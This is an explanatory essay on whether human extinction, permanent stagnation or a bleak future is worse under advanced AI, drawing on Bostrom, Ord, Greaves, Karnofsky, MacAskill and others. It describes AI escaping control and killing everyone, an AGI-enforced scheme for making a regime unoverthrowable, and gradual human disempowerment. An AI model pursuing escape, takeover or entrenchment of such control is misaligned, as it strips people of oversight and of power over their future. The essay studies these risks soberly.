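# Human extinction or permanent stagnation: how the two outcomes of advanced AI compare, and how people value a world that simply continues

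## The question and the concepts it needs

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may shape humanity's whole future, and much of the worry about it concerns human extinction. The future could also go badly if humanity survived but the world never improved again. Philosophers disagree about whether such a world would be better or worse than extinction, and by how much. Three imagined futures make the disagreement easier to state.

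In one future, AI systems more capable than any human escape control and kill everyone. The machines that remain feel nothing, so no successor takes humanity's place.

In another, governments agree to stop AI everywhere, or a single worldwide regime stops it, and the restrictions spread to any research that might bring it back. People have roughly today's medicine, incomes and lifespans for as long as there are humans. This is a plateau, meaning that progress levels off near or somewhat above the present level and stays there.

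The remaining future has the same unchanging order and lasts just as long, but most lives in it are miserable. It is one kind of bleak future, meaning a lasting future in which most lives are bad or barely worth living. Today's world already contains both comfortable and miserable lives, so the border between a plateau and a bleak future depends partly on the proportion of each.

### Why advanced AI raises the question

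AI could lead to any of these futures. It might destroy humanity, it might give some government the means to keep a social order from changing, and fear of either result might lead people to give up AI permanently.

Researchers' estimates of the danger are high and vary widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects higher estimates from individuals. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems pursue what people intend, put the chance of extinction within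 a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, with no time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these estimates would be a mistake because they cover different periods and rest on different conditions.

The survey's wording also combines two different outcomes in one probability. One is a world with no people, and the other is a world full of people who have lost their power over events and whose lives might be pleasant, drab or dreadful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly criticizes public debate for often grouping mass mortality, the collapse of states, biological extinction and permanent loss of human control under the same heading.

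A separate danger is lock-in, a state of the world that is very hard or impossible to change. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that rapid technological change made a plateau look less imminent, but he could imagine one in which "a stable global regime blocks further technological change". He added that ubiquitous surveillance might help make such a regime impossible to overthrow. Watching a whole population takes enormous labour, and AI could do much of it.

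Preventing extinction can also increase the risk of permanent stagnation. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which catalogues ways AI could kill everyone, proposes no remedies, but it notes that most remedies seem to involve some balance between security and liberty, and that the power to prevent everyone's death has to exist somewhere. Bostrom worried that one such power, coordination strong enough to monitor the entire world population indefinitely, would bring its own risk of permanent stagnation. Stagnation is one of his four classes of existential risk, which are risks of either extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for a good future.

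Legislators have begun to propose giving up AI, or at least superintelligence, meaning roughly AI that surpasses human intelligence. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a US bill that would ban superintelligence permanently. The bill would also direct the United States to seek agreements against building it anywhere in the world, according to Sanders's office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Its definition includes systems that merely match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, according to the same office's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Alex Sobel, a British member of parliament, introduced a bill with a similar aim the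 same month. Bills of that type very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, and the British government declined to support this one, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

A ban on superintelligence would not by itself produce a plateau, because medicine, energy and much else could keep improving without superintelligence. For a plateau, the restrictions would have to widen to cover those fields too, and never be lifted.

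*Why a research ban?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that the restrictions would have to widen. The site accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that calls for a global ban. If better algorithms made it possible to train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, the measures needed to prevent superintelligence would become onerous and fail sooner, so the research has to stop as well. It is less clear whether the restrictions would be permanent. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the same site, discusses finding a transition to superintelligence that does not kill everyone, which suggests a very long wait more than giving up superintelligence for good. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also reads Yudkowsky and Soares that way. But he warns that even a pause meant to be brief could become a "de facto permaban", and that the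 apparatus needed to enforce a pause could make the world more totalitarian.

### Three comparisons that people run together

People who seem to disagree about these futures are sometimes comparing different pairs of them.

Whether a bleak future could be so bad that extinction would be better depends on welfare, which is how well or badly a life goes for the person who lives it. A life worth living contains more good than bad for that person, so its welfare is above zero, while a life with more bad than good falls below zero. Bostrom accepts that on some theories of value there are conditions much worse than nonexistence, although he does not pursue them. The case for preferring extinction is easy to see if most lives in a bleak future are below zero, but much weaker if most are dull and hard but slightly above zero.

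Fırat Akova (2026), in *Not all extinctions are equal*, describes a world undergoing ecological collapse, where the dwindling population agrees that its future will be grim and everyone chooses a painless death. Akova suggests that preventing this extinction might even be wrong. That verdict does not automatically carry over to AI, because the example assumes consent and painlessness. In Akova's scenario of AI that escapes its developers' rules, billions of people die in agony without having consented. Someone can consistently hold that an empty world is better than a miserable one and that a massacre is a terrible way to bring about an empty world.

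Comparing extinction with a continued status quo is different, because the lives in question are like the ones people lead now. Anyone who thinks that most of those lives are worth living has some reason to prefer that the status quo continue. How strong that reason is depends on whether more lives of the same kind make the world better, which is disputed. People can also prefer extinction here without imagining any tyranny. Akova notes that some would welcome an end to the harm that humans do to animals, to nature and to one another.

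Another comparison is between the status quo and a flourishing future, in which people live much longer and better than they do now. It concerns what is lost if life never improves. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, many of which superintelligence might cure. That is a serious argument against a permanent plateau, but it does not show that a plateau is as bad as extinction, because extinction would also prevent those cures and end everything else.

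People usually confuse one comparison with another because of a word such as "catastrophe". A writer may call stagnation a catastrophe because it falls far short of what humanity might have achieved. A reader who associates the word with everyone dying may conclude that the two outcomes are about equally bad, and that a stagnant humanity would have little to lose by risking extinction. People also confuse the bleak future with the plateau when they would rather see humanity end than live for ever under a cruel regime, and apply that preference to a world much like the present one.

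### Ranking outcomes and measuring the distance between them

Ranking outcomes puts them in order from best to worst but doesn't show how far apart they are. People can agree on the order and still disagree about the gaps, as the philosopher Derek Parfit showed in a passage that Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost everyone would agree that this list runs from best to worst. Parfit believed that most people see the larger gap between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the gap between the two wars was very much greater, because the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. In his view, killing the last 1% would also prevent nearly all of human history.

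People who rank a flourishing future first, a plateau second and extinction last can still place the plateau almost anywhere between the other two. Those who value the continuation of human life above all will place it near flourishing, while those who think nearly all the value of the future depends on capabilities humanity does not yet have will place it just above extinction. Parfit's example cannot settle this, because the survivors of his 99% war might rebuild and flourish, whereas people on a plateau never do.

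Public statements about AI often rank outcomes without saying how much better one is than another. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. This ranking leaves open how large a risk of losing control they would accept for a good chance of success. They have to face that question because they also consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

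Expected value is the standard way of handling such a risk. It is the sum of the values of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Bostrom gives a simple case. Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 years if someone launches it successfully, because medicine then keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Suppose that a failed launch kills everyone at once. If failure has a probability of 50%, launching gives an expected 0.5 × 1,400 + 0.5 × 0 = 700 years, against 40 for never launching. Launching comes out ahead as long as the risk, *x*, satisfies

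(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%.

If success gave people 60 years of life instead of 1,400, a gain that Bostrom also considers, they would still rank success first, going without advanced AI second, and death last. But at a 50% risk of death, launching now would give an expected 30 years, less than the 40 people would have without it. Launching would be worth it only if the risk were below one in three. The acceptable risk is lower because success is now closer in value to the status quo. The calculation also assumes that every year of life is worth the same. Someone who cares more about the next 40 years than about the years after them would accept less risk.

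### Whose gains and losses count

The example includes only people who are already alive. This reflects a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on particular people, often those who already exist. On an impersonal view, an outcome can be better or worse without being better or worse for anyone in particular, so the good lives that extinction would prevent can count as a loss. Bostrom takes the person-affecting view in this paper and leaves the impersonal one for later work.

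The choice matters a good deal. Bostrom responds to the slogan that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by saying that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because everyone now living will die of something. This is a fair reply if one counts only the interests of people alive today, though dying in thirty years is still better than dying tomorrow. On an impersonal view, it leaves out the main difference between the two cases, which is that people alive today will be succeeded by children and grandchildren if nobody builds superintelligence, whereas extinction would leave nobody.

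*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a study of how the prospect of extinction affects people's patience, describes two views of how much extinction would destroy. Extinction seems worse than the sum of all the individual deaths, because it also takes away human history and a potentially glorious future. But perhaps the past has value only for what it offers people now alive, and a future only if it comes about.

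The choice of view also affects how we judge the plateau and the bleak future. If only existing people count, a plateau that lasts a billion years is no better than one that ends when the youngest person now alive dies. Misery that begins two centuries from now would not count against a future either, which many people will find hard to believe. A broader person-affecting view can avoid that conclusion by holding that a miserable life is bad for whoever lives it, even if that person does not exist yet.

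## What counts as extinction, stagnation and a bleak future

The ranking also depends on which futures "extinction" and "stagnation" cover, whichever lives one counts. Most writers on the subject start from Bostrom's 2013 definitions, which are more technical than everyday usage and classify some futures in ways few readers would expect.

### Bostrom's four classes

The classification depends on technological maturity, which Bostrom defines as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A mature civilisation could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, re-engineer human biology and create conscious, superintelligent artificial minds. It counts as mature even if it does none of these things, as long as it could develop and use the technologies easily and quickly once it decided to.

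Bostrom defines human extinction, one of his classes of existential risk, as humanity dying out before it reaches technological maturity. If humanity matured, realized a good part of its potential and ended only because of hard physical limits, such as the heat death of the universe, he would call that an existential success.

Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never reaches maturity. One form is unrecovered collapse, in which humanity loses much of its present economic and technological capability and never regains it. Another is a plateau, in which progress levels off far below maturity. In a third, recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers for a very long time, until humanity dies out without having matured.

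In a flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity but permanently falls far short of the value it could have achieved. Bostrom calls the realization "unconsummated" if humanity never puts its technology to good use, and "ephemeral" if a good start is bound to decay. In his example of an unconsummated realization, machines without conscious experience replace biological minds, leaving a very wealthy civilisation with arguably nobody to enjoy the wealth. In the remaining class, subsequent ruination, a civilisation matures with good prospects but later loses them permanently, perhaps through an encounter with hostile extraterrestrials.

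In these definitions, Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, not only the human species. He counts life as intelligent if it can develop language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He sees no reason to think that the boundary of a biological species matches what people have reason to value. He suggests that it might be very good if our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with people like us, and that ruling out such changes for ever might itself be an existential catastrophe. So every human being could die without "human extinction" in his sense, as long as intelligent machines carried on.

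The definition of stagnation doesn't depend on misery, so a plateau counts as stagnation whether everyone on it is healthy and content or wretched. A future can also be bleak without being stagnant. Bostrom describes a small population scraping by in a wrecked ecosystem, with great technological powers that it doesn't use. He classes this as a flawed realization rather than stagnation because the population has the technology.

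Bostrom's definition also doesn't require an existential catastrophe to be bad all things considered, though he expects that most would be. He points out that one could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain. A painless extinction that prevented endless torture would be such a case. He also notes that the criteria for extinction and stagnation are purely descriptive, whereas identifying a flawed realization requires a value judgment. One can therefore establish that a world has stagnated and still ask whether it is better or worse than an empty one.

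The classes do not perfectly fit Bostrom's general definition of existential risk, which is about the loss of humanity's potential for "desirable future development". A plateau destroys that potential only if technological maturity would have brought something desirable. Bostrom thinks it plausibly would, since mature technology could support enormous numbers of long and fulfilling lives, but someone can accept the classification and reject this claim.

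### Ord's dystopias

In *The precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by what becomes locked in, rather than by technological maturity. He describes extinction as a world without humans and unrecoverable collapse as a world without civilisation. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation survives, but in "a terrible form, with little or no value".

He then divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, but it lasts because no individual can safely stop taking part. EA Forum's *Dystopia* illustrates this with a thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which everyone lives under two rules. They must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and they must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the system but obey it for fear of the others.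 In an enforced dystopia, such as the world of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, some people want the system and impose it on the rest.

Most people in a desired dystopia support it. Ord's examples include worlds that never recognize some grave injustice, worlds permanently committed to a single fundamentalist religion, and worlds in which people replace themselves with machines that cannot feel. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (2020) points out that such a world could come about without any sudden rise in deaths or economic damage. The people living in it might never see it as a catastrophe.

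A "dystopia" here is a future that lacks much of the value it could have had, whether or not it contains suffering. According to a post on the EA Forum, a future might count as a dystopia under classical utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by their total happiness minus suffering, even if everyone forever enjoyed the quality of life of the most privileged people in today's richest countries. This is because worlds designed to produce the best experiences would contain vastly more happiness.

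Ord takes a similar view in a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*. He writes that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present condition, anything that "simply locks in the current state" would be an existential catastrophe. His example is irrevocably giving up further technological progress, which he compares to parents deciding not to educate their child. The child does not suffer immediately, but the long-term results may be catastrophic.

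The comparison with an uneducated child has limits. That child grows up worse off than the same child would have been with schooling. But the people who would have lived in a flourishing future are mostly different individuals from those who would live on a plateau, so the plateau may leave nobody worse off in that way. The analogy is therefore easier to accept on an impersonal view than on a person-affecting one. Ord also doesn't say exactly how much potential must be lost, only that the greater part is gone and very little remains. A comfortable plateau therefore meets his definition only if the future it rules out would have been far better.

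### Greaves on loss of expected value

"Potential" is hard to define. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives a counterexample to defining it as the value of the best future that is still possible. In it, a dictatorship takes over the world and will very probably last until humans die out, with about a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. The best possible future is still as good as before the takeover, so potential in this sense has not fallen, even though this kind of takeover is just what people have in mind when they worry about existential catastrophe.

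Greaves therefore prefers a definition in terms of expected value. On her account, an existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity, and she measures the fraction against a baseline in which humanity goes extinct at once and painlessly. Let *V* be the expected value of the future as things stand, *V*(C) its expected value if event C happens, and *V*(X) its expected value if humanity immediately and painlessly dies out. Leaving permanence aside, C is an existential catastrophe if

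*V* − *V*(C) > α × (*V* − *V*(X)),

where α is the "large fraction". She thinks that 90% would be a reasonable figure, and so would 50%.

In an invented example, extinction is worth 0 and the expected value of the future is 100. A permanent plateau worth 60 destroys 40% of that value and is not an existential catastrophe at either threshold. If the plateau is worth 5, it destroys 95% and qualifies at both. A bleak future worth −50 destroys 150%, so it is worse than extinction. Unlike Bostrom's classes, the formula puts all three outcomes on a single scale, but someone must first decide what each is worth.

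It also fails if the future is worth no more than extinction, because then extinction destroys no value and cannot serve as a benchmark. Greaves acknowledges this, and adds that people who don't think extinction is very bad may still want a word for outcomes such as a permanent tyranny, and would need a different benchmark to define it.

In another of her examples, a dictatorship takes over the world and AI makes it impossible to overthrow, but only the inner circle knows this. Everyone else still hopes for liberation, which is reasonable given their evidence. If they learned the truth, they would expect a much worse future, but Greaves thinks the catastrophe happened at the takeover and the discovery would only reveal it. Her definition is therefore based on how much value an event would cause to be lost, not on any bad news it brings.

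The condition of permanence excludes a stranger case, which she admits is unrealistic. A sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in torment, and after 2200 life returns to normal. The loss could be as great as that from extinction, but it isn't permanent. A definition that doesn't separate how bad a state is from how long it lasts will mislead some readers.

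### Four questions

These futures are easier to compare if we ask whether anyone survives in each, whether anything still changes, how good the lives are, and whether anyone can reverse the situation.

Each question can be read in more than one way. "Anyone" might mean only human beings, or it might include AI successors, the artificial minds that could replace humanity and carry on a civilisation. Change might mean only technological change, which is all that matters for stagnation in Bostrom's sense, or it might include changes in art, religion and politics, which could continue for ever on a technological plateau. The quality of lives might refer to the average or to how many people fall below zero. Whether a situation can be reversed might depend on who tries, since its rulers might easily reverse one that its victims cannot.

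Judging whether a loss can be reversed requires separate evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes possible futures by whether humans survive, how much civilisational capacity remains and how much influence people have over events. But it notes that such a description cannot establish that a loss is irreversible, because the same loss may be temporary in one setting and permanent in another.

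| Future | Does anyone survive? | Does anything still change? | How good are the lives? | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented world that never builds advanced AI | Yes | Culture and politics do; technology may not | Good | Yes, unless the means of resuming are gone |
| AI successors that replace us | Machines only | Probably a great deal | Unknown; no welfare at all if they feel nothing | Humans cannot |
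| Well-kept humans without power | Yes | Yes, but humans do not steer it | Comfortable | Humans cannot |
| Rich world tyranny | Yes | Whatever the rulers allow | Anything from comfortable to terrible | The rulers could; the subjects perhaps |
| Small population after a collapse | A few people | Little, or slowly | Hard, but perhaps worth living | Only if rebuilding is possible |

The contented world may not be stagnant on Bostrom's definition. If its people could build superintelligence quickly but choose not to, they could presumably gain the other powers of a mature civilisation easily too, and so they already count as mature. If they have destroyed the research, the skills and the factories, and nobody can ever start again, they are on a permanent plateau. Daily life might be exactly the same in both worlds. If a later generation is free to change its mind, giving up AI has so far only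 caused a delay.

Almost every writer uses a different label for the replacement of humanity by AI. Suppose that people die out and leave behind an advanced civilisation of machines that feel nothing. In ordinary usage humanity is extinct, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also uses "human extinction" to mean the disappearance of every living member of *Homo sapiens*. For Bostrom, Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and the outcome is a flawed realization. Greaves concludes that the best definition based on extinction alone is the premature end of intelligent life that is also sentient, meaning able to feel, so the machines do not count as survivors. If people chose to be replaced because they did not realize how much less valuable the machines were, Ord would call the result a desired dystopia.

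Bostrom and Greaves agree that the end of the human species need not be a catastrophe if its successors have rich and happy lives. Greaves extends this to unfeeling machines, provided that they go on to create large numbers of beings whose lives go very well. She is speaking from an impartial point of view, which the people about to be replaced may not share. Akova imagines a gentler route, in which people freely choose to move into a digital paradise until no biological human is left. Whether those people have died depends on whether the digital inhabitants are the same people or only copies.

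Humans who live comfortably under AI rule, with no say in what happens, have survived by any definition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* still treats this as a separate existential outcome, permanent disempowerment, if people have lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's course and any realistic way of regaining it. People who hand many decisions to machines are not disempowered in this sense as long as they can still challenge the decisions and revise the arrangement. Permanent disempowerment is hard to classify in Bostrom's scheme, which counts AI as part of "humanity". Humanity could therefore reach technological maturity while human beings lived like well-treated pets, and deciding whether anything had gone wrong would require a value judgment.

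A tyranny over a rich world is a plateau if its rulers block new technology and probably a flawed realization if they perfect it. Ord's term "enforced dystopia" fits both. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he described "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime confines people to extremely constrained lives. Some tyrannies would not be bleak futures. If the subjects are healthy, prosperous and mostly left alone, their lives may be well worth living even though they are not free. A regime that tortures or starves most of its subjects would be a bleak future. Reversibility also comes in degrees. If the tyranny were overthrown despite the 1% chance, Greaves suggests that one might describe what happened as an existential catastrophe followed by an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that raises expected value about as much as a catastrophe lowers it.

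Ord also told Fitch about a collapse that ruins the environment and leaves people as foragers for ever. In Bostrom's terms this is an unrecovered collapse, and its permanence is hard to establish. Survivors might be expected to rebuild eventually, so Bostrom thinks a plausible scenario has to explain why they never do. A critical resource might be gone for good, the human gene pool might degenerate irreversibly, or people might be unable to forget a way they had discovered for tiny groups to bring down civilisation. Even if people had not recovered by a particular date, recovery might still be possible. It is also far from obvious that this future is bleak. Human beings were foragers for most of their history, and anyone who thinks those lives were worth living should hesitate before calling a return to them worse than extinction.

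### The charge of techno-utopianism

One objection to measuring stagnation against technological maturity is that the definition already assumes what a good future looks like. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, trace this definition to a "techno-utopian approach" with three sources. Transhumanism is the view that exploring posthuman ways of being is valuable, total utilitarianism is the view that people should make total well-being as large as possible, and strong longtermism is the view that in some situations people should choose whatever has the best effects on the very long run.

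Cremer and Kemp's main example is a world in which people live sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's classification counts both this world and near-term extinction in a nuclear war as existential catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp think many people would find it counterintuitive to treat the two as morally equivalent. They also doubt that the values behind the definition are widely shared, and cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of views that includes utilitarianism. They grant that an unpopular view may still be true, but worry that a small and influential group could recommend dangerous policies for all of humanity to protect a future that few people have asked for.

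One reply is that two outcomes in the same class need not be equally bad, just as influenza and rabies are both viral diseases but rabies is far deadlier. This is correct, and Bostrom's remark that an existential catastrophe need not be bad at all supports it. But he also writes that stagnation and the other non-extinction classes are "of comparable seriousness" to extinction, because the losses of expected value could be similarly enormous. Cremer and Kemp have not misread him, and the billion-year society is a strong example against his claim of comparable seriousness.

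Another reply, from Bostrom, doesn't depend on utilitarianism. He argues that our present understanding of value may be badly confused, so it makes sense to preserve and improve humanity's ability to recognize what is valuable and pursue it. A permanent plateau would prevent later generations from acting on what they learned. This is a good argument against making any arrangement irrevocable, but it gives less support to using technological maturity as the measure. A patient and equitable society with a billion years to think might come to understand value very well, and if it remained free to change course, it would have lost nothing permanently. The argument also counts more heavily against extinction than against a plateau, because people on a plateau can still think.

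Cremer and Kemp propose studying extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethical issues of what is good or bad about extinction and about different forms of society. The four questions partly achieve this, since only the question of whether lives are good plainly requires a theory of value. But the separation cannot be complete. Deciding whether sentient machines count as survivors requires deciding what about humanity is worth continuing, and Akova similarly argues that nobody can define and classify existential catastrophes without relying on their own values. Greaves doubts that a purely descriptive definition would be of much help to people who disagree about values. They might agree on which events to call existential catastrophes but would still disagree about how bad those events are.

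### One name for extinction and stagnation

People often say "existential risk" when they mean the risk of extinction, and Convergence Analysis recommends saying "extinction" instead. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* (Arepo, 2022) criticizes the field's vocabulary more broadly as biased and ambiguous.

The combined term makes stagnation sound as bad as everyone dying, and it can also weaken the case against extinction. Almost every moral outlook gives some reason to prevent the death of everyone alive, but far fewer give a strong reason to prevent a contented world from stagnating. Someone who doubts the need to prevent stagnation may come to doubt the need to prevent extinction too.

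Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint, since many of the cases are not obviously about the existence of anything. She keeps the word partly for continuity with earlier discussions, and suggests that it could refer to the existence of a flourishing future. She also has good reason to want a term that covers both kinds of outcome, because the same technologies could lead to either, so anyone weighing a policy has to consider them together. But a single figure for "existential risk" is of little use for that purpose without separate figures for extinction, stagnation and the other outcomes.

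## Whether a stagnant world could last, and how AI could fix it in place

To claim that a world has stagnated permanently, one needs a reason why it would never recover, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that several bad centuries are not enough. But permanence does not require change to be impossible. A dictator who could free everyone but never will keeps the world as fixed as one who no longer can. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, therefore defines lock-in by uncertainty. Before a feature of the world locks in, it could turn out in many ways in the long run, and afterwards only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can.) *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, endorses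 this definition and notes that a locked-in society might still go through endless booms and busts, as long as it never left a narrow range.

### The arithmetic of duration

Suppose that a social order has the same probability, *h*, of ending in any given year. It then lasts 1/*h* years on average, and its chance of lasting *t* years is

(1 − *h*)^*t*.

If the order has a 0.1% chance of ending each year, it lasts 1,000 years on average, but its chance of lasting 10,000 years is only about one in 22,000. Its yearly chance of ending must be below about 7 in 10 million for an even chance of lasting a million years, and below about 7 in 10 billion for an even chance of lasting the billion years or so that the Earth may remain habitable.

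Risks from different causes add up. If the deaths of rulers, rebellion, foreign conquest and changing values each have a 0.1% chance per year of ending an order, it lasts about 250 years on average. Removing three of the four causes extends that to only 1,000 years. To last a million years, an order has to suppress every cause almost completely.

Since nobody knows the true hazard, very long durations are more likely than the average hazard suggests. If a regime has a 90% chance of facing a yearly hazard of 0.1% and a 10% chance of facing a yearly hazard of 1 in 10 million, its chance of lasting a million years is about 9%, nearly all of it from the possibility of the lower hazard. Using the average of the two hazards would put the chance at practically zero. So it matters a great deal whether any technology could give a regime a hazard as low as 1 in 10 million.

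### Continued growth and continued ordinary life

The world has been getting a few per cent richer every year for generations. This cannot go on for long, though people who picture the world simply continuing often picture this growth continuing too. Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, assumes growth of 2% a year, which doubles the economy about every 35 years. After 8,200 years the economy would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so every atom would have to support several economies as large as today's world economy.

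In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky responds to readers who thought that ever-increasing creativity could keep improving life without using more material. He grants that this would make wealth depend less on raw materials, but argues that people and their creations would still be made of atoms, and each atom would have to yield more value than everything humanity now produces.

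Karnofsky sees three ways for the present pattern to end. Growth could fade, a catastrophe could destroy the economy, or growth could accelerate until it reaches physical limits. He thinks acceleration is more likely than a fade, because growth has sped up over history and AI could greatly increase the number of minds doing research. An economy that doubled every year would reach those limits within about 250 years.

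This argument is about growth rates, and ordinary life could continue without growth. People could raise children, work, argue and make music in an economy of constant size for as long as the planet supported them. Growth has to end even in the best futures, since a technologically mature civilisation has little left to invent. On a plateau, it ends early and has to stop almost completely. Even an economy that grew by 0.01% a year, too slowly for anyone to notice in a lifetime, would be about 10⁴³ times larger after a million years.

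### Why past regimes ended, and what AI could change

Many rulers would have liked to keep their societies unchanged forever. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, lists the main things that stopped them. Rulers die, new generations bring new values, governments cannot monitor everything, droughts and other natural events upset their plans, and other societies attack. Many modern governments also want to improve their citizens' lives, which means changing things. Karnofsky and MacAskill argue that advanced AI could weaken or remove most of these obstacles.

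Even the most secure tyrant loses power when he dies. AI might end ageing by speeding up medical research, or make digital minds possible, which would not age. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind to a computer, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then staffing the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Longer lives would also give rulers a selfish reason to entrench themselves, because they would enjoy their power for much longer.

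Rebellions can succeed because rulers depend on soldiers, police and officials who may refuse orders. MacAskill summarizes a scheme from *AGI and Lock-in* that would remove this dependence. A dominant power trains an AGI to understand a constitution and makes enforcing it the AGI's goal. The power builds all military and police systems to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from making disloyal machines. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all. As the military and police systems learn and change, the power reloads the original AGI to check that their goals have stayed the same. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to say what the US Constitution means.

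Values could stop drifting too. Most future minds may be artificial, and whoever makes them could choose their preferences. Parents or governments might eventually be able to choose children's preferences as well. MacAskill therefore thinks a dictatorship after AGI would probably have willing subjects, since its rulers could design them to approve of it and would not need to watch them. Even without a dictator, each generation could ensure that the next kept its moral beliefs, and people could make themselves permanently certain of a religion or loyal to a party. Karnofsky adds that a digital society could keep several copies of anything important and restore whatever had changed.

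Karnofsky considers military competition the source of change most likely to persist, because advanced societies could still attack one another. But it could end if one country gained so large a lead in AI that it had no serious rivals, or if the great powers divided up territory and had AI enforce the treaty. It could also end if defence became much easier than attack, particularly between star systems. Even if competition persisted, it might predictably lead to the most aggressive and hardest-working beings gradually taking over, which would be a kind of lock-in that nobody had chosen.

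A regime would not need all these tools at the start. MacAskill describes leaders who can secure their power for 10 years, then use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage lasted twice as long as the one before and carried a 10% risk of collapse, the regime would have about a 17% chance of surviving 17 stages, or 1.3 million years. If the risk also halved at each stage, its chance of never collapsing would be about 81%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how a regime with a substantial early risk of collapse might still last almost indefinitely.

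The ability to fix a society in place may never be used. Karnofsky replies that an open society can change course at any time, whereas a few years under leaders who want lock-in might be enough to make the society's condition permanent. Over a long enough period, even a small yearly chance of such leaders taking power becomes a large one overall. The argument is persuasive unless open societies also use advanced technology to protect their openness, which Karnofsky considers possible.

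The case for a lasting AI-enforced order has two weak points. First, it assumes that engineers can give an AGI exactly the goals they intend and keep those goals stable over very long periods, which present methods cannot guarantee. Restoring the AGI from copies can undo accidental changes, but not a mistake that every copy contains, such as a constitution that fails in circumstances its drafters did not foresee. Second, a regime that is secure at home is still exposed to any rivals it has not dealt with.

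Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the less developed parts of his argument. MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, roughly the spread between how well and how badly it might go, to fall by about a third this century, which would leave most of it remaining at the century's end. He thinks most of that fall will come from causes other than extinction or AI taking power from humans.

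### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control of their future without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Wages and salaries have made up about 60% of US national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, institutions lose much of their reason to look after people. People could still vote and boycott, but they would have less money and bargaining power to back up either.

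Competition drives the change, because a company that insists on human oversight falls behind one that doesn't. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits also has little incentive to represent its citizens. Losses in one area weaken people's defences in another. For example, citizens might try to use the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from automation could use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would not show that workers were safe.

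In relative disempowerment, the milder scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain well off, perhaps through welfare payments or company shares, while nearly all economic activity comes to serve purposes that have nothing to do with them. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials until even necessities become unaffordable. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction.

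Technology and output may grow quickly in both scenarios, and only the human position becomes fixed. It might be very hard for people to take back control, because they would have lost the means to do it, such as strikes, votes and taxes. They would have no tyrant to overthrow, and anyone who gave power back to people would lose out to competitors who didn't.

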